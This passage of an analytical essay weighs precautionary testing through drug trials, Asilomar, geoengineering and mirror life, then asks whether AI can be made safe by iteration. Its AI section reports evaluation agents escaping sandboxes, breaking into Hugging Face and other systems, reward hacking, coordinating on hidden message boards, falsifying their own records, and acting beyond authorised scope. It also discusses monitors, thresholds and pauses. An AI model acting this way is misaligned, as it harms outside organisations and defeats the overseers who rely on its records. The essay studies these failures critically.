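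This is a good objection to a rule that bans everything not yet known to be safe, but it does not apply to the European Commission's version of the precautionary principle, which requires measures to be proportionate. In London a proportionate measure would have been a lower dose and a longer wait. The guideline, under which companies have gone on testing drugs, is precautionary in this sense because it requires such measures for every new drug before there is proof that the drug is dangerous.

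Peterson's examples also differ under the four conditions. A first drug trial exposes a few volunteers under close observation, whereas billions of people were using mobile phones before anyone could have observed an effect that takes thirty years to develop. Peterson is right, however, that some knowledge can come only from testing on people and that accidents will happen again, so a regulator who refused to accept any accident would have to stop the trials.

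### What a clean record proves

Some drugs cause harm much more slowly than TGN1412 did. Attarwala describes fialuridine, a treatment for hepatitis B. In a pilot study, 43 patients took it for two or four weeks, and doctors initially found no sign of liver damage. Statistically, 43 good results are weaker evidence of safety than they may seem.

Suppose each trial has the same chance *p* of causing harm and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* safe trials in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians count a value of *p* as ruled out if it would produce such a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest value not ruled out satisfies

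(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, or *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound on *p* is about 3/*n*. The table gives exact bounds because this approximation is inaccurate when there are only a few trials.

| Safe trials in a row | 95 per cent upper bound on the chance of harm | How often a danger of 1 in 1,000 would leave this record |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 99% |
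| 43 | 7% | 96% |
| 300 | 1% | 74% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

After 300 safe trials, a one-in-a-thousand risk of harm per trial is still possible, since 300 trials at that risk would all be safe about three times in four. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on whether the harm can be contained. If a drug harms one user in a thousand, doctors can withdraw it after the first few cases, but if a single failure would ruin everything, nobody will be able to act on what they learn from it.

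The bound also applies only to trials of the same kind. For fialuridine, the 7 per cent covers courses of up to four weeks, so it did not apply to the longer trial that followed. In that trial, one patient suddenly became ill in the thirteenth week. The researchers took everyone off the drug, but it was too late to prevent severe liver damage in other patients. Five patients died, and two survived only because they received new livers.

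### The gene-splicing moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to give *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents. Colleagues feared that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to hold off on certain experiments, including those that would give bacteria genes for toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or DNA from tumour viruses.

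About 150 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should replace the moratorium. They agreed to match the containment to the estimated danger. Low-risk experiments needed little more than good laboratory practice, and the riskiest permitted ones needed sealed rooms with filtered air. In case these physical barriers failed, researchers would also use bacteria so weakened that they would die outside the laboratory. The scientists ruled out a few experiments for the time being, such as splicing DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

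The American National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this scheme into detailed guidelines in 1976. The estimates of danger were largely guesses, but researchers could now test some of them safely. In a high-security laboratory, one team spliced the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the modified bacteria. They reported in 1979 that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. By then the NIH had begun to relax the rules, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most routine experiments.

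Berg considered Asilomar a success because research resumed under rules that the public could trust and no known disaster followed. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, had signed the 1974 letter but came to regret it. He thought the scientists had burdened their own field with rules against an imaginary danger.

The absence of a disaster fits both accounts, as it did for the strengthened dam. The mouse experiments are better evidence, and they support Watson's view that most of the dangers were small. But nobody had that evidence in 1974, and a seven-month pause on some experiments was a small sacrifice to avoid a possible epidemic. The strict rules of the following years are harder to defend, although the NIH relaxed them as evidence came in. By van de Poel's standard, the scientists were also wrong to draw up the rules largely among themselves.

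### Solar geoengineering

Small experiments could reveal much of what people at Asilomar wanted to know, but this isn't true of solar geoengineering, the cooling of the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space. In the best-known proposal, aircraft would spray material into the stratosphere to form a thin haze of droplets.

In *A Test for Geoengineering?* (2010), Alan Robock and three colleagues argued that nobody can test this method properly without deploying it. A small release can show whether a nozzle makes droplets of the right size in clean air. But in full use, aircraft would spray into air that already contained droplets, and much of the new material would make those droplets bigger. Bigger droplets reflect less sunlight for their weight and fall sooner, so a small release can't show how much material full use would need.

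The effect on the climate is even harder to test, because natural variation hides it. Suppose the world's average temperature varies at random by about 0.1°C from year to year. To detect a cooling of 0.1°C with reasonable confidence, scientists would need roughly eight years of readings before the release and eight after it. An effect one-tenth the size takes 100 times as long to detect, so a cooling of 0.01°C would require about 800 years of readings on each side. Regional rainfall, which matters more to farmers, is noisier than global temperature. Robock and his colleagues concluded that observing the climate's response would take a large intervention lasting a decade, which could itself disrupt food production.

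Volcanoes provide some evidence. The 1991 eruption of Pinatubo in the Philippines cooled the world by about half a degree, but its haze lasted only a couple of years, whereas geoengineers would have to maintain theirs for decades. The physicist David Keith has proposed starting with a small amount and increasing it slowly while scientists watch for problems. That is more cautious than full deployment, but it would be the beginning of deployment, and scientists would learn little about its effect on the climate in the early years.

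Recent experiments are small. In May 2025 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced a programme of about £57 million that included several outdoor experiments. In one, a balloon would expose milligrams of mineral dust to the stratosphere and then bring the dust back. Others would spray seawater to brighten clouds, or pump seawater onto Arctic ice to thicken the ice. Stardust, an American-Israeli company that raised $60 million in October 2025, said it hoped to begin outdoor tests in 2026.

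Tests this small can easily meet the conditions of containment and reversibility, and they can answer useful questions about equipment and chemistry. But they do not resemble full use, even in how safely people could stop it. Researchers can end a small release at any time without consequence, whereas if a haze had hidden decades of greenhouse warming, stopping suddenly would bring much of that warming back within a few years.

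### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and its DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Chemists can make some mirror-image molecules, but nobody has made a mirror organism.

In December 2024 a group of scientists (38, according to CNRS Le Journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*) argued in *Science* that nobody should make a mirror organism. They published a 299-page technical report at the same time. Several of them had seen making mirror organisms as a long-term goal of their own research until their analysis changed their minds, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. Their warning is stronger evidence because it went against their own interest.

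Living things recognise one another's molecules largely by shape, so an immune system might fail to detect a mirror bacterium, and enzymes that destroy ordinary bacteria might not work on it. The viruses and microbes that prey on bacteria would have the same difficulty. A mirror bacterium would find less food, since many nutrients have the wrong handedness for it, but some have no handedness. If it could live on those, it might spread slowly through soil, water and living hosts with very little to stop it.

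Several steps in this argument are uncertain. British government science advisers have pointed out that the reversed shape might also make it harder for the bacterium to infect ordinary cells, according to kz24.news's Russian-language report *Опасность зеркальной жизни*. Researchers might weaken the bacterium so that it could not live outside the laboratory, as they did with others after Asilomar, but people would also learn from the weakened strain how to make a strong one. RAND's *Mirror Life* warns that once a viable organism exists, the knowledge needed to reproduce and modify it could spread quickly.

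A first trial of a robust mirror bacterium might fail all four conditions. One escape could establish the bacterium permanently, and people would have no obvious way to remove it. A summary of RAND's strategy, reprinted in Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, says there are few reliable early warning signs. Seeing a colony behave harmlessly in a dish would also tell researchers little about how it would behave in a forest. They can test parts of the argument without running that trial, for instance by exposing immune cells to mirror-image fragments that cannot reproduce.

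The case for a ban does not require certainty about the biology, because people would give up little. The main practical promise of mirror biology is drugs that the body breaks down slowly, and chemists can make the molecules for those drugs without a living mirror cell. If the sceptics are right, a ban would mean losing an interesting organism to study and perhaps a cheaper way to manufacture the drugs.

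There is still time to decide what to do about mirror life. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, expects that scientists might be able to create it in ten to thirty years, and describes policy discussions as still emerging. The biologist John Glass has said that almost everyone agrees it is "a very, very bad idea", but Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that preventing it is proving harder than one might think. Proposals include screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, and restricting research aimed at a complete mirror cell without restricting work on useful mirror molecules.

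In July 2026 RAND proposed a strategy for the United States to stop anyone from creating mirror life. The strategy starts with China and relies on open research and shared risk assessments, because the materials and skills are available in many countries and secrecy could provoke a race. An agreement among allies alone would leave out some of the laboratories most capable of creating mirror life.

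## Can AI be made safe by releasing it, watching and correcting?

We would lose little by banning mirror life, because chemists can make the useful molecules without creating the organism. Banning advanced AI would mean giving up much more. People already use AI every day, and many of the benefits its supporters hope for would come from systems nobody has built yet. The usual alternative to a ban is to treat AI like cars and planes, which engineers made safer by releasing a version, watching what went wrong and correcting it in the next one.

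Barnett and colleagues defend this method by arguing that most technologies develop in small steps, and that AI systems will pass through many stages between being powerless and being able to take over the world. They say Microsoft is somewhere in that range today, because nobody could easily switch it off but it could not easily conquer the world. AI systems at that level could resist control in some circumstances but not others, so people could observe problems and correct them. They say this has worked so far, and that OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, noticed problems and patched them, without finding any general solution.

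Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a worldwide ban on developing advanced AI, think the method fails once a system is powerful enough to kill everyone. In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, they say engineers can test their ideas only before that point, but the ideas have to work after it, "on the first try". They do not think slow progress would help. If people enslaved young dragons, they say, it would hardly matter how quickly the dragons grew, because the adult dragons would roast their owners. Barnett and colleagues answer that dragons do not exist, so nobody knows whether a slow upbringing would make them safer.

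### What each argument needs

Even if AI progresses gradually, some system will be the first that could do irreparable harm, and nobody will have tested safety methods on one quite like it. But gradual progress can keep the difference between that system and earlier ones small.

Suppose ten steps separate today's models from a system that could defeat us, and a safety method that works at one step has a 95 per cent chance of working at the next. If developers find and repair every fault before the last step, only a failure at that step can cause disaster, and the chance of disaster is 5 per cent. If the faults stay hidden, the original method has to work at all ten steps. The chance of disaster is then 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent, the same as if developers had skipped the intermediate steps.

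Besides a long series of intermediate models, the iteration argument therefore needs faults to appear while people can still repair the damage. Developers have to notice and understand those faults before they build the next model, and their fixes have to work on more capable systems. These are roughly the conditions for a safe first trial, applied to a whole series of trials.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires one of these conditions to fail at the critical step. To justify their confidence, they also have to explain why methods that worked at nine steps would almost certainly fail at the tenth. One possible explanation is that a system that seeks power has a reason to behave well until it can succeed, so the most important fault would not appear earlier. Nobody has observed the critical step, but events in 2026 provided evidence about how well developers notice and repair faults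 in current systems.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran them without all the safeguards on its released products, to see what they could do. The agents, copies of a model working on tasks by themselves, were supposed to have no access to the internet or to one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got round both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They later gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

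OpenAI gave three outside researchers access to the records, two from METR, which tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. They attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Agents that joined often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some others refused to take part. OpenAI says the effort did not improve their scores.

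After OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched the records of its own tests. On 30 July it announced, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. The models could reach the internet because Anthropic and the partner that built the tests had misunderstood each other about the setup. In the most serious case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. Another model published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic later reported a fourth incident, found in a further search in August.

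| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the break-ins | July 2026 | Four incidents, the earliest in January 2026 |
| Scale | About 700 agents working together | Seven test runs, each with one agent working alone |
| How the developer found out | A security alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced a break-in | A search of old records that began on 23 July |

### How well did correction work?

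Supporters of iteration can say that the harm was limited, that people found it, and that both companies changed their practice within weeks. The main cause at OpenAI was also a familiar problem, reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way its makers did not intend. OpenAI already had a suitable remedy, monitors that read a model's written reasoning. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in if they had been running on these tests. In a later experiment, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

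But the company had earlier chances to correct the problem. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. In early July, after the agents had overloaded a shared service, security staff closed a known gap and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the agents' messages. The staff in charge did not realise what the messages were for, and by 8 July the agents had found a way round the fix and had a new message board.

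Anthropic's experience also shows how a developer can miss or misunderstand a fault. Its checks before release had not alerted it to misbehaviour this serious, and the two victims it could reach in July had noticed nothing. At first it mainly blamed the test setup, since the models had been told they had no internet access and seemed to believe they were in a simulation. After a closer study it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence with a bias towards carrying on. Its new live monitors reliably catch this behaviour, but another new monitor, which reads the records afterwards, would have missed the worst incident because it relied on the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

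There is some evidence that repairs carry over to newer models. Anthropic built a simulation of the worst incident. In it, Claude Mythos 5, the model responsible for the incident, was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. For two newer models the figure was lower, but still about 30 per cent. The newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the result is weak evidence of what they would do on the real internet.

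Anthropic investigated a possible cause in a separate experiment that endangered no one. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company deliberately trained a model on 80 faulty training environments. In each, models had either cheated during real training or could have. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. Anthropic's ordinary models misbehaved less. This suggests that researchers can learn about dangerous behaviour from contained trials, at least when cheating in training is the cause.

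Some agents tampered with the evidence, which is the most worrying finding for the iteration argument. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20 per cent of the agents they studied showed interest in altering the records of their own actions, and that about 7 per cent of the records contained small falsifications. The tampering was aimed at the automatic scorer and only rarely seemed meant to deceive people. But investigators rely on the same records, so a method that fools the scorer could also hide a fault from them.

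None of these systems could have killed everyone, so the incidents do not test safety methods at the step where Yudkowsky and Soares expect those methods to fail. But the incidents make it harder to assume that developers will notice and understand a fault before they build the next model. In the ten-step example, each fault they don't notice and understand in time raises the chance of disaster from 5 per cent towards 40.

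### Pauses, thresholds and safety cases

OpenAI stopped one kind of training on the latest models it intended to release. The pause lasted two weeks, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). On 26 August, OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. The company also introduced stricter rules for responding to alarms. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

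Some of the new safeguards become compulsory once a model reaches a certain level of ability, called a capability threshold. For example, OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July tests, uses tools during this kind of training or in an evaluation. It applies its strictest security rules to a newer family of models, Astra, which it thinks may have a critical level of cyber capability.

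A threshold, like the closure limit for the Thames Barrier, is useful only if people apply the safeguards early enough. But AI developers have to test a model to find out whether it has crossed the threshold, and in July the tests themselves caused the harm. It therefore seems wise to test every new model under the safeguards for the level above the one its developers expect.

Anthropic paused outside partners' cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also suspended its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. By the end of August it had resumed both sets of tests and most of the training. Even before the incidents, it had struggled to find faults quickly enough. By the spring it was producing training environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to them for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent.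 Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct alarms as false.

Outsiders have checked only part of this. The investigators in July did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or planned remedies (Greenblatt, 2026), so the evidence that OpenAI's practice has improved comes mainly from OpenAI. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate its four incidents. According to The Decoder, METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, and wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents.

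In late September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Supporters of iteration can say the method worked, since the company found a fault and held the model back. Critics can reply that a newer model still had the same kind of fault two months after the break-in.

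The same month, OpenAI proposed safety cases before major training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system or activity is acceptably safe. The proposal moves the burden of proof towards the developer, as the Wingspread statement does for companies in general. It also applies before training begins, which matters because the model that led the July attack was an internal one that OpenAI never meant to release. But a safety case, like the safety arguments for nuclear tests and colliders, can contain a mistake. If a developer's tests missed a fault, a safety case based on those tests would miss it too.

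### What does a delay cost?

In his working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) tries to calculate what people alive today would lose by waiting to build superintelligence. He thinks building it is more like risky surgery for a fatal illness than like Russian roulette, because everyone now alive will otherwise die of something else. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what we wanted might cure most diseases and reverse ageing.

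His simplest model assumes that the average person has 40 years left. With superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it lengthens the average life when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

This is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. The limit depends heavily on the assumed benefit. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

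This model compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while researchers make the system safer. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent and 1 person in 40 dies each year. Waiting a year then loses an average of 28 years of life per person, because those who die miss their chance of a very long life. The year that everyone else lives in the meantime reduces this loss to 27 years. Lowering the risk by one percentage point adds an average of 14 years per person, so waiting another year is worthwhile if safety research lowers the risk by more than about two percentage points in that time.

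With the same death rates and a starting risk of 50 per cent, the best delays come out as follows.

| Share of the remaining risk that research removes each year | Best delay |
|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 10% | About 9 years |
| 50% | About 4 years |
| 90% | Less than 2 years |

Bostrom finds the same pattern in his own figures. The longest delays come when safety research moves at a moderate speed, because waiting achieves little if it is very slow and a short wait is enough if it is very fast. Nobody knows how fast safety research will reduce the risk, or how large the risk is to begin with, so people who accept his framework could still disagree about whether to wait nine years or not at all.

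Under many of Bostrom's assumptions, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. The pause would let researchers study the real system, but it protects people only if the system can't do harm during that study. At OpenAI in July, the harm happened during testing. Bostrom also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the calculation leaves out future generations. Bostrom acknowledges that he considers only people alive today, and the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* adds that a final judgement must include other important factors. Counting future generations could change the answer completely, because they would lose little from a ten-year delay and everything from extinction. Bostrom showed in 2003 that very long delays can be best if we count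 them. Häggström therefore thinks it is irresponsible to publish the case for speed first and leave the rest of the analysis for later.

He also doubts the model's assumptions about what people want. He expects that the average person would find it absurd to accept even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence. This is less demanding than requiring everyone's consent, and it addresses a real difference from Bostrom's analogy, in which a heart patient decides about his own operation, because a company that launches superintelligence decides for everyone.

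### Competitors who do not wait

A pause by one company may let a less careful one get ahead. Suppose the leading developer could launch a system with a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, or pause for a year and reduce the chance to 5 per cent. A careless competitor's system would have a 20 per cent chance. If the competitor launches first with probability *p* during the pause, the total risk is 5 + 15*p* per cent. The pause makes people safer only if *p* is below one third, so the developer should pause only if its lead is long enough to keep *p* below that level.

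Anthropic adopted a similar position in February 2026. Semafor reported that month that the company's new policy had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. In the example, this is reasonable for a company that really is more careful than its competitors. But each company can believe that it is the more careful one, and then none of them pauses, although everyone would be safer if they all did.

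Anthropic accepts that companies cannot solve this by acting separately. In August it said the world would benefit if the industry adopted, as soon as possible, a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate its pace. OpenAI expects many other models, including ones anyone can download, to soon be about as capable as those that attacked Hugging Face. A pause by just two or three companies would therefore only briefly keep others from getting such capable models.

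### Does international law already require precautions?

States could solve part of this problem by binding all their companies at once. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), three legal scholars in Hong Kong, argue that states already have a duty to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction, even though scientists disagree about how large the risk is. They base this duty on the precautionary principle, which they say is a general principle of international law, and on the right to life in human rights law, which obliges states to protect people as well as not to kill them. In a 2022 survey that they cite, more than a third of AI researchers said AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

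The first step is disputable. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the exact legal scope of the precautionary principle is still debated. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body declined to decide whether precaution was a general principle of international law when it ruled on the beef hormone dispute in 1998.

A precautionary principle like the one in the Rio Declaration only prevents a state from using uncertainty as an excuse not to act, so the duty to act has to come from the right to life. A similar combination has worked in the European Union, where precaution and a separate duty to protect health together justified restrictions on pesticides. But the EU has a court that can enforce the result, and no court has comparable authority over all the countries where companies develop advanced AI.

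The duty is also too general to settle how fast AI should develop. A state might claim to meet it by licensing large training runs, requiring safety cases or banning superintelligence. Another state could argue that the right to life also protects patients who would die during a pause. The legal argument therefore gives governments a reason to act on the danger, but they would still have to compare the risks of going ahead with the harms of waiting.
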